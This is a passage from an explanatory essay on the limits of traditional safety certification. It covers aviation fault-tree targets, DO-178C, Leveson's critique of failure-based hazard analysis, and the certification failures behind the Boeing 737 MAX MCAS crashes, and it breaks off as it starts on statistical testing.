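# Limits of traditional safety certification for autonomous and learning-enabled systems

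## How does traditional safety certification work, and what must be known in advance?

Safety certification is a formal decision by an authority or an independent body that a system is safe enough to use. The certifier makes this decision before the system enters service, based on prescribed evidence. Airliners, railway signals, nuclear plant controls and many medical devices go through some version of this process. The manufacturer sets out what the system must do, what could go wrong and why the design can handle it, and the certifier approves the design or sends it back.

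Traditional safety certification developed around machines whose behaviour engineers specify before building them. Two groups of critics think it suits newer systems poorly, for different reasons. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied software-related accidents since the 1980s, argues that ordinary software had already undermined the usual analysis, because accidents can happen when no part has failed. Others worry about systems that learn their behaviour from data, or that work in open surroundings such as city streets, where nobody can write a full specification in advance. The conventional process has a good reputation for large passenger aircraft, which makes them a useful case to examine before judging either complaint.

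### From hazard to probability target

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Its guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes the evidence that manufacturers can offer for a system such as the one that manages fuel on a large jet. That system's computers pump fuel among the tanks to keep the aircraft balanced, and they keep the engines supplied.

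Early in the project, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each of the system's functions stopped or went wrong. This helps them identify hazards, which are system states that, in some environmental conditions, lead to a loss such as death or injury. The FAA uses the term "failure condition", which is a little narrower because a failure or an error must contribute to each one. The computer scientist John Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that failure here includes malfunction and unintended function, which are often worse than loss of function. For example, the crew may have time to work the pumps by hand if a fuel computer stops working, but may not if it moves fuel to the wrong end of the aircraft without alerting them.

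The engineers then grade each failure condition by its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. There are five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", which means several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. Losing fuel to every engine is catastrophic because it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The probability of a catastrophic failure condition must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

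That figure is a rough budget. The FAA traces it to British regulators who worked on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left one per ten million hours for all such causes together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. Rushby derives the same number from a fleet of 100 aircraft that accumulates about ten million hours over its life. Modern fleets have thousands of aircraft, so by that reasoning the target should have become stricter. It has not changed, and the FAA defends it on the grounds that the safety aircraft systems have achieved in service is acceptable.

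In addition to the numerical requirement, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, so there must be a second way to perform the fuel function.

### The fault-tree calculation

To find out whether two channels are enough, engineers use failure-based hazard analysis, a family of methods that trace accidents to components failing to do what their designers intended. In some of these methods, the analyst starts with each component and works out what its failure would cause. In a fault tree, the analyst instead starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. If an event requires several causes together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, provided the causes are independent. If any one cause is enough, the analyst joins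 them with an OR gate and can approximate the event's probability by adding theirs, as long as the causes are rare.

Suppose that either fuel channel can do the whole job, and that each fails with probability 1 in 100,000 during a one-hour flight. The top event is the failure of both:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is 1 in 10 billion, ten times better than the target. The figure comes from combining two fairly ordinary boxes, and nobody had to run them for 10 billion hours to get it.

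Everything here depends on independence. Suppose that 1% of failures hit both channels at once, because they share a power supply, or a leak soaks the bay that houses them both, or the same mistake sits in both designs. The tree now needs an OR gate under the top event, with the independent double failure on one branch and the shared failure on the other:

(0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² + (0.01 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

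The result is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the target. The shared 1% contributes about a thousand times as much risk as the other 99%. A third channel exposed to the same shared cause would barely reduce the risk. To get below one in a billion, the designer would have to show that no more than about one failure in 10,000 is shared.

The FAA is stricter still, because it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant shows that they are independent. A shared failure that starves the engines would therefore also break the absolute rule, however unlikely the failure is. So applicants study independence separately. They check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, consider outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for specification, manufacturing or maintenance errors that could affect both channels.

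The joint probability of failure can also rise over time. If the second channel is a standby and nobody notices when it fails, the chance that it has already failed grows with every hour since the last check. After 1,000 hours at the same failure rate, that chance is about 1 in 100, and the joint probability is back to 1 in 10 million. Meeting the target would require checking the standby about every ten hours. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the binding rule on these analyses, introduced explicit limits on such hidden failures after weak design standards for them had contributed to accidents and incidents.

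### Software, where there is no failure rate

Engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and processors from experience in service. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure only if certain conditions trigger it. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex one, because nobody can determine all its possible states or because it would take too many tests. The applicant may then use development assurance, a planned programme meant to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity class determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorous that programme must be.

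The governing documents come from industry bodies, and the FAA recognises them. ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods, fault trees among them. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, down to the point where engineers stop analysing a component for safety and simply write requirements for it. For software, DO-178C takes over there. Rushby gives the count of objectives at each level of its predecessor, DO-178B:

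| Failure condition | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | about 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | none |

DO-178C raised the number of objectives for the most critical software to 71. At the higher criticality levels, people independent of the development team must also do some of the work.

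For the fuel computer, a system requirement might be that each engine's feed tank must hold a minimum quantity of fuel. Software engineers would turn this into a more exact requirement that the software open the transfer valve when the feed tank is low and the centre tank is not empty. Programmers would then write code for that requirement, testers would write tests for it, and the records would link each piece of code and each test back to its requirement.

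Level A adds a demanding test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. For every condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing that condition alone can change the outcome. The valve rule needs three tests, one where both conditions hold and two where only one of them fails. Testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby explains that this matters because if no requirement-based test reaches a branch of the code, either a requirement is missing or the branch should not be there.

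Most of this is verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements. Validation checks that the requirements are the right ones, and is harder to trace through records.

There is an oddity in the scheme. The targets are probabilities, while the software objectives are all about correctness, and more of them apply at the higher levels. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by others, is to ask how probable it is that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure:

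P(software fails) ≤ P(it is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and test heavily to reduce the probability that it will fail. Aircraft certifiers in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on the development process to make imperfections unlikely.

The FAA certifies complete aircraft or engines, never a fuel computer alone, because experience has shown that many dangerous situations arise from interactions among supposedly separate systems. The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance. Engineers employed by the manufacturer but approved by the FAA do much of the checking. The process ends with an approved type design, a description that every aircraft of the type must match.

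Other industries use the same basic structure. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industrial control, grades safety functions from safety integrity level 1 to level 4. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars, with levels from A to D, where D is the strictest. Engineers assign a level based on how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and whether the driver could keep control.

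### The four things the process takes as known

Before the aircraft carried a passenger, the engineers needed four kinds of knowledge to get from the hazard assessment to the type design.

In traditional certification, the FAA expects applicants to validate that the requirements are "complete and correct", and every later step depends on this. If a requirement for a valve is wrong, for example, code that implements it faithfully will pass every test based on it.

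Traditional safety certification requires engineers to identify hazards in advance. A fault tree, for example, starts from a top event that somebody has already thought of, and the FAA relies on experienced engineering judgment to decide whether the list of hazards is complete. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) attributes the difficulty to phrases such as "everything that could go wrong", which describe a potentially infinite space that people must explore with finite resources. Engineers can sometimes identify hazards without understanding a system's inner workings. The FAA gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict.

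Traditional certification requires known limits on the operating environment. Applicants have to consider outside conditions only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent, and the FAA publishes probabilities they can use without further justification. For example, it counts a crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff or landing as occurring on one flight in a hundred, and a gust at the design limit as occurring once in 100,000 flight hours. Some conditions, such as air colder than −70 °C, have no accepted figure, and an applicant who wants to assume a probability below 1 must justify it. Engineers can compile such a table because aviation has spent decades standardizing its environment through controlled airspace, standard runways and licensed pilots.

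The design also has to stay as described. The FAA's finding holds for an aircraft that the manufacturer builds to the approved design and the operator flies and maintains by approved procedures. If the manufacturer changes something, it must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. Sometimes a short statement that the old analysis still applies is enough, but a larger change may need a new plan for showing compliance.

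None of this knowledge has to be perfect. Designers add safety margins for unforeseen conditions. When data on a novel system are too limited to validate an assumption, the FAA asks for extra conservatism in the analysis or the design. It lets operators relax some of that conservatism later, for example by lengthening the interval between checks, once service experience supports it. The process can handle considerable uncertainty about how often events occur, but it is much less helpful when nobody can state what the system is supposed to do.

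### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

A prescriptive rule tells the manufacturer what to build or which method to use. Early safety regulation was mostly prescriptive. Investigators studied an accident, and the authorities then required whatever practice would have prevented it. Building codes still work this way, and Rushby considers the approach effective when people apply it diligently. But it relies on lessons from past accidents, and this weakness matters more as new systems become less like old ones.

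A goal-based rule states the result and leaves the method to the applicant. The rule that catastrophic failure conditions must be extremely improbable is goal-based, and the FAA describes its guidance as "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. DO-178C falls between goal-based and prescriptive rules. It specifies the reviews and tests developers must perform and the documents they must produce, but not how to write the software. It allows alternative methods that meet the intent of an objective, but it never explains that intent, so few applicants find it easy to show that a method meets it. Safety cases, which require the applicant to write out the whole argument for safety, are more goal-based than DO-178C.

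The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from its probability rules because it found that evacuations vary too much to define scenarios from which an applicant could calculate probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. This fallback seems sensible, but only for equipment that regulators already understand well enough to know which features to require.

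### Why certifiers are conservative, and whether it has worked

Approval is easier for a system that resembles one already in service. For a failure condition in the "major" class, similarity to an existing system and a satisfactory service history are usually enough. For a catastrophic failure condition in a complex system, an applicant who relies on similarity must establish it rigorously, in both design and use, and typically needs the earlier system's full design data. Novel designs are harder to approve, and the FAA can write special conditions that apply to a single unusual design. Certifiers are cautious because a flaw in an approved design is repeated in every aircraft built to it, and one crash can kill hundreds of people, though an engineer with a better idea may see this caution as obstruction. The loss of Air India flight 171 in June 2025 killed 241 of those aboard, about three-fifths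 of the year's onboard deaths worldwide. Investigators had not settled the cause at the last report, so the crash is not yet evidence about certification, but it shows the scale of loss that certifiers have in mind.

Commercial aviation's safety record under this approach is strong. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights over 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million over 2012–2016. These five-year averages are a better guide than single years, which are noisy. IATA's figures imply that the fatal accident rate rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, while the United Nations aviation agency, which counts differently, reports a fall from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

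It is unclear how much certification affects accident rates, because they also depend on pilots, maintenance, runways and air traffic control. According to IATA, the accident rate for jets over the five years to 2025 was 5.37 per million flights among African carriers and 0.14 in North Asia. These rates are based on few accidents and the fleets differ, but differences in how the jets were certified could hardly explain a nearly fortyfold gap.

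When Rushby wrote, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. Software had also prevented many deaths. Ground-proximity warning systems largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into terrain. Such accidents had once caused half of all aviation fatalities.

Rushby attributes the good record as much to the industry as to the standard. Investigators examine accidents and incidents carefully, and the lessons feed into later rules. Passenger aircraft are all fundamentally alike, and big changes arrive in generations ten or twenty years apart, slowly enough for a committee to keep up. DO-178 came out in 1982 and reached its third revision only in 2012. A small number of firms with long experience do the work, and the aircraft makers watch their suppliers closely. A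 company that builds delivery robots would gain none of these advantages by adopting DO-178C. Even in aviation, these conditions are uneven. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and 19% in Africa, and Rushby worried that outsourcing was already eroding the firms' experience.

He also doubts that Level A achieves what the calculation requires. Software has contributed to several serious incidents in systems that had run for far less than a billion hours, which suggests a failure rate of perhaps one in ten million per hour, or worse. If the heavy testing of whole aircraft accounts for a factor of a thousand, the development process itself may achieve only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection. He concludes that the approach works rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well or why. An expert quoted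 in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) is harsher, calling belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C "superstition, not science or engineering".

Essentially all the flight-software failures that Rushby could trace from incident reports came from improper requirements, and none came from programming errors. He suspects the problems arise in the handover between ARP4754 and DO-178, where one group of engineers turns what the aircraft needs into instructions for another group to implement.

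## What is Leveson's critique of certification, and do the Boeing 737 MAX accidents support it?

Software engineers could take some comfort from Rushby's finding that flight-software failures come from bad requirements, since it suggests that the programmers did their part. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, draw a less comforting conclusion from the same pattern. If software that works exactly as specified can cause accidents, they argue, then certifiers who look for failures and coding errors will miss most of the danger. Their argument has seven premises:

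1. Engineers created the standard methods of hazard analysis at least 40 to 60 years ago, mainly for electromechanical equipment, and assumed that accidents happen because components fail.
2. Software can satisfy every one of its requirements and still contribute to an accident.
3. Flawed requirements cause most software-related accidents, and coding errors cause few.
4. Software connects components in ways that violate the independence assumptions behind risk calculations.
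5. Nobody can calculate a sound probability that software will behave unsafely, or that the people who now supervise it will make a mistake.
6. Rigorous development and formal proof can show that software matches its requirements, but they cannot repair a wrong requirement.
7. Early design decisions have the largest effect on safety and are the hardest to change, so assurance that starts after the design comes too late.

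Leveson concludes that certifiers can no longer establish the safety of large, software-heavy systems by analysing failures and collecting evidence after the fact. She argues that engineers have to design safety in from the beginning, using a hazard analysis that covers more than failures.

### Reliability and safety

Much of Leveson's critique depends on the distinction between reliability and safety, two words that people often use interchangeably. Reliability is the probability that something does its specified job for a given time. Leveson defines safety as the absence of losses such as deaths, injuries or serious damage.

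A system can be reliable but still unsafe. In her lecture slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), Leveson describes an incident in which every part did what its designers intended. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

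A system can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* reproduces an example from ARP4761 in which an aircraft loses its brakes while taxiing. If the crew gets a warning, they steer clear of obstacles and call for a tug, and ARP4761 rates the loss as having no safety effect. Without the warning, it rates the same loss as "major" because the aircraft may roll into the terminal.

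Redundancy, such as the fuel system's second channel, improves reliability. But a second missile computer built to the same requirement would have picked the same live missile.

### How often are the requirements to blame?

Requirements can look sensible and still be wrong. Leveson's standard example is an Airbus A320 that overran a runway at Warsaw. The software kept pilots from deploying the thrust reversers in the air, where they would be dangerous. When the aircraft landed, its wheels hydroplaned, and for this and other reasons the software did not register that the aircraft was on the ground. Because of this, the pilots could not use reverse thrust when they needed it, and the aircraft hit a small hill beyond the runway.

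Testers who compared this code with its requirement would have found nothing wrong. A formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program matches its specification, would have succeeded too. Leveson and Thomas add that writing requirements in a formal language may hide such mistakes, because experts in other disciplines find formal requirements harder to review.

Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who helped found the field of program proof, supports their argument. He told a workshop in 1996 that researchers ten years earlier had expected programmers to embrace formal methods as programs became larger and more critical. Programs had since outgrown what those methods could easily handle, he said, and there had been many failures, but nearly all of them came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. The world "just does not suffer significantly from the kind of problem" that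 the research was meant to solve. The remark is thirty years old, but it carries weight because Hoare was conceding a point against his own field.

Leveson made a stronger claim in a February 2020 column. She wrote that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen over 40 years involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her experience is impressive but hard to use as a statistic, because the sample is her own and the claim depends on what counts as "complete". She says that when others blame the program's logic, she always traces the flaw to inadequate requirements, but with hindsight an investigator can describe many coding errors as something the requirements should have ruled out. Aviation also puts enormous effort into removing coding errors, so the errors that remain will mostly be of other kinds, even if that effort is extremely valuable.

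Still, Rushby reached the same conclusion about aircraft from incident reports, and as a specialist in formal methods he had no obvious reason to favour it. The blogger egdaylight traces the idea to Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper "The Limits of Correctness" and to the software engineer Michael Jackson. In her 2020 column, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, Leveson accused a National Academies report on the subject of proposing to build a software architecture first and generate the requirements later. Daniel Jackson, Millett and Martyn Thomas (not Leveson's co-author Thomas), who edited the report, replied with some irritation that it made the same arguments she did and cited earlier sources for them. Leveson reread the report and apologised. The dispute matters mainly because it shows how much the two sides agree about requirements.

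### Coupling and probability

Leveson's argument about coupling is clearest in another runway accident, in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev Tu-204 touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers closed, as at Warsaw. But the Moscow pilots believed the reversers were deploying, and because the runway was short, they applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers closed, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. An analyst who studied the switches, the software and the pilots separately could have found each one's behavior reasonable.

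A fault tree cannot easily represent this. The analyst could multiply the probability of a soft landing by the probability that the pilots apply power, but the pilots applied power because they expected the reversers to work, so the two events are not independent. Nobody has a failure rate for pilots applying power, either.

Leveson and Thomas go further and reject probabilities for software altogether. Leveson's slides mention two scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment, from the 1980s and 2002, in which results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. An error that large could make a system that fails once in a million hours appear to meet the one-in-a-billion target. Daniels and Tudor (2022) support part of the claim in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, arguing that statistical methods for software make unwarranted assumptions and produce overly optimistic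 failure rates. They are more hopeful than Leveson about what can replace the statistics, because they think engineers can produce evidence that software is safe before it enters service.

One of Leveson's arguments is weaker than it looks. She says that every accident she has seen involved a system whose risk assessment showed that the accident could not happen. But certifiers approve only systems with acceptable risk figures, so every approved system that has an accident will have had acceptable figures. Judging the assessments would require knowing how many systems with similar figures never had an accident.

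Researchers can also estimate software failure rates after long service, as Rushby did for some flight software. These estimates come too late for the original certification, and they may not hold if the software's environment changes. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference software, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

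### Building safety in

Leveson and Thomas's last premise is that many developers leave validation until after they have designed and built the system. By then a serious flaw is expensive to fix, so engineers have a strong incentive to look for a small patch that they can defend as "safe enough". Few people in the field would disagree. Jackson and colleagues also want safety requirements to shape the design. However, they want the developer to build the design around an explicit argument for safety, and Leveson distrusts such arguments when people write them after the design is finished.

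The premise fits certified aviation less well than other industries, because aircraft makers start assessing hazards early. They also look for more than broken parts, since aviation's "failure conditions" include unintended function. Leveson answers that the method is still bottom-up. The latest version of ARP4761 considers interactions among failures of functions, but she thinks this misses the point, because functions can interact dangerously even when none of them has failed.

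Leveson and Thomas still want engineers to specify systems in advance, with much more work on concepts, requirements and documentation before anyone writes code. They criticise developers who skip these steps. They want designers to record their assumptions so that later engineers can tell when a change has made one of them false. They also oppose removing people from complex systems, because they think doing so would lead to disaster.

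In their article, Leveson and Thomas ask how anyone will assure that components implemented with AI meet their safety requirements, but they leave the question open. In asking it, they assume that someone can write those requirements. Other authors have done most of the work on whether this is possible for components that learn from data. Leveson and Thomas also leave open how certification should change. Their main concrete proposal is STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control as well as failures.

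### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is the obvious test case because a large manufacturer certified it under the process that Leveson criticises, and several official bodies then examined what went wrong. Boeing designed the original 737 in the 1960s with short landing gear, which left little room under the wing for the MAX's larger, more efficient engines, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing), the engine housings produced lift that pushed the nose up. As a result, the pilot needed less force to keep pulling the nose up, which certification rules forbid.

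Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It also made the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

In notes on the website of his research institute, SRI, Rushby considers the first version fairly safe. It acted only when the angle of attack and g-forces were both high, a combination that pilots rarely meet. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also needed help at low speeds, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6° to 2.5°. The stabilizer could physically move only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations would take it as far as it could go.

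The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If the pilots moved the stabilizer back with the switches on their control wheels, MCAS stopped. Five seconds later, if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the crash of Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20° higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on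 board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, as Boeing's procedure for a runaway stabilizer directs. But the nose was already too far down to control comfortably, and they had to keep pulling on the column. From the flight data, it seems they later turned the switches back on. MCAS then activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

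### A hazard rated "major"

Boeing's functional hazard assessment had listed this hazard as "uncommanded MCAS" operation and rated it "major" within the normal range of flight, two classes below "catastrophic". A major failure condition does not require a fault tree, so Boeing did not draw one.

The rating also made a single sensor acceptable. Boeing reported 25 activations of the stall warning, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours of 737 service. That is about one per 10 million hours, a hundredth of the rate allowed for a "major" hazard. The same rate would have been borderline for a "hazardous" rating and about 100 times too high for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have excluded the design regardless of the rate, because no single failure may have catastrophic effects. The FAA (2022) put the single sensor first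 in its list of safety issues with the aircraft and the repeated commands second.

Why did the engineers choose "major"? They expected pilots to deal with the problem. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing made, all consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- Pilots would easily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counteract it by using the controls in the normal way.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
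- Pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorised.

To check the rating, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. In the real aircraft, a faulty sensor also shook the captain's control column in a false stall warning and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore faced a much clearer problem than the airline crews did.

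Investigators disagree somewhat about how thoroughly Boeing tested the more powerful version. According to the NTSB, pilots reevaluated the hazards in the simulator after the 2016 redesign and left the rating unchanged. Indonesia's investigators found that the simulator tests covered only the 0.6° limit and never let the stabilizer move the full 2.5°. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activation, but judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed flight crews would completely undo each movement.

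FAA guidance led Boeing to expect pilots to respond within about three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in less than two, but MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the electric trim. On earlier 737s, pulling back would have interrupted a nose-down trim command. Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to trim the nose down while the pilot pulled back. Near the end, the force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 that the rules allow for a short effort with both hands.

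A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They landed safely, but took three minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out what to do. Since even a successful crew needed that long, the assumed response time of three seconds looks far too short.

### What regulators knew

After the second crash, the FAA asked experts from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff to review how it had certified the flight controls. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently judge whether the work Boeing proposed for certifying it was adequate.

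The panel found that Boeing had not kept the certification documents up to date as MCAS changed and had not consistently updated the hazard assessment. No document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The information was spread across so many documents that the panel found it hard to assess whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

Boeing did brief the FAA's flight-test staff on the wider use of MCAS before the certification flights, and it described the change in one of the system documents. But it did not revise the stabilizer safety assessment, where the FAA's flight-control specialists would have expected to find the change, so the information did not necessarily reach the people who needed it.

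In March 2016 Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' operating manual because it would work automatically in the background and pilots would rarely encounter it. The FAA agreed, which the panel says left the FAA board that determines training needs without full information about MCAS. The Lion Air crew therefore had to diagnose a system that their manual did not mention.

The panel did not object to the FAA delegating checks to Boeing employees, since most aviation authorities delegate in this way. But it found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists, and that some of the office's engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. It also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who made findings on the FAA's behalf.

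### Was it a software problem?

Rushby thinks the accidents had nothing to do with software assurance. As far as he knows, MCAS met its requirements. In his view, the flaws lay in its conception and design, which ARP4754 covers, and DO-178C worked as intended. He condemns Boeing's "shocking derogation of basic safety engineering and certification practices". He blames software only for making it possible to attempt such a complicated fix. He wrote while the investigations were still under way, but later findings mostly support his view of MCAS itself.

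*Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) explores the opposite hypothesis, that flaws in software engineering played a critical role in the accidents. It identifies four possible flaws in Boeing's process, but Bergstra and Burgess were outsiders relying on public claims and speculation, so these are possibilities to investigate more than findings.

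The aircraft's display software is a better counterexample. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Only about 20% of airlines had. This was an ordinary implementation error, the kind verification is meant to catch. Boeing found it in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the indicator, and Indonesia's investigators concluded that the missing alert made the fault harder for pilots and mechanics to diagnose. The missing alert did not cause the crash, but it weakens the claim that all the software worked as specified.

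Leveson and Rushby both say that the requirements for MCAS were wrong and that better programming would not have fixed them. Rushby treats this as a reason to improve systems engineering and leave software assurance alone. Leveson thinks that certifying correct software in a badly conceived system does little to protect passengers. Rushby also suspects that formal tools could help with system design by checking a model of the whole system before anyone writes code. A simple model of MCAS in which the sensor stays wrong and the pilots only partly correct each movement would probably have shown the stabilizer reaching its limit, although someone would still have had to think of including imperfect pilots.

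### The method, or a failure to follow it?

Boeing could have avoided the accidents with existing methods. Indonesia's investigators say a failure modes and effects analysis, which works upwards from each component, could have identified the dangerous dependence on one sensor. This poses a difficulty for Leveson's critique, because the analysis is a failure-based method from the mid-twentieth century. Unlike the missile test and the Warsaw landing, the accidents began with a failed sensor, and a conventional second sensor would have been a large part of the remedy.

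The panel's findings on documents and communication also point to poor practice. ARP4754 already includes objectives for managing changes to requirements and tracking assumptions, and the panel thought Boeing could have met them more robustly. Some newer rules and methods on system integration and human factors were available when Boeing certified the MAX, but the company and the FAA applied them only partly or not at all.

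Yet Boeing followed the official method at the most important step. FAA guidance allowed it to assume that pilots would respond correctly, and gave no clear direction on testing that assumption when several alerts sound at once. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. This weakness was known fifteen years before the FAA certified the MAX. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design, and called for better ways to validate assumptions about how people respond to failures.

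The rating system made it especially dangerous to assume that pilots would cope. The process required a fault tree only for hazards that engineers rated as severe, and the severity of this one depended on how pilots would respond. Once Boeing had assumed they would cope, the process no longer required the analysis that might have exposed the reliance on a single sensor. A careful company could have made this mistake with the first version of MCAS, but the second version made the consequences much worse.

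The clearest evidence against the method concerns the rule for modified aircraft. The MAX was legally a change to an existing design, so Boeing had to assess only the changed parts and whatever they affected. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors. It told the FAA that complying with every regulation and standard does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. This is close to Leveson's position, and the regulators who reached it had no stake in her theory.

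In *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, Lopes Rose lists four weaknesses in the guidance that contributed to the accidents. The standards integrate human factors poorly with safety analysis, give little help in identifying assumptions, are poorly suited to accidents that do not come from failures, and handle circular or nonlinear causes badly. The first two match the NTSB's independent findings. The other two depend more on Leveson's theory, although the loop in which MCAS and the pilots repeatedly counteracted each other's inputs is a good example of a circular cause.

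The accidents most strongly support those of the seven premises that concern requirements and development rigour. They provide less evidence on whether software failure can have a probability, because engineers had a fair estimate for the sensor but lacked one for the pilots. They also support Leveson's complaint about late fixes, since MCAS grew from a minor correction into a powerful one during flight testing, and the safety analysis was not adequately updated.

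Before the accident reports appeared, Leveson suggested that investigators should look beyond MCAS to competition with Airbus, the FAA's resources and the growing autonomy that regulators had given Boeing. She said she was speculating. The panel's later findings on staffing and delegation gave some support to her points about the FAA's resources and Boeing's autonomy. The findings do not show that a different hazard analysis would have changed the outcome, because a company under pressure can neglect any method.

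One aircraft also cannot show how often the standard process goes wrong. The same panel says that FAA certification played a major role in limiting airline passenger deaths in the United States to one in more than ten years, and that the standards for pilot response had served the industry well for decades. Those standards work well when a malfunction is obvious and happens once. But MCAS repeated its command every few seconds while the same faulty sensor set off many misleading warnings in the cockpit. The NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers check every other airliner with US certification for the same untested assumption about pilot response.

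## Can enough testing make up for an incomplete specification?

If nobody can write down everything a system must do, testers can instead run it and count the accidents, but the long time this takes is a problem. The testers need no theory of how the system works, and a city street supplies hard cases that no engineer would have thought of. A low enough accident count should be reassuring whether the software came from written requirements or from training data.

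### Testing without a failure

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Now suppose testers want to show that the rate is below some limit r. If the true rate were r or worse, they would see t failure-free hours with a probability of at most e^(−rt). They choose t to make that probability small, namely 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want:

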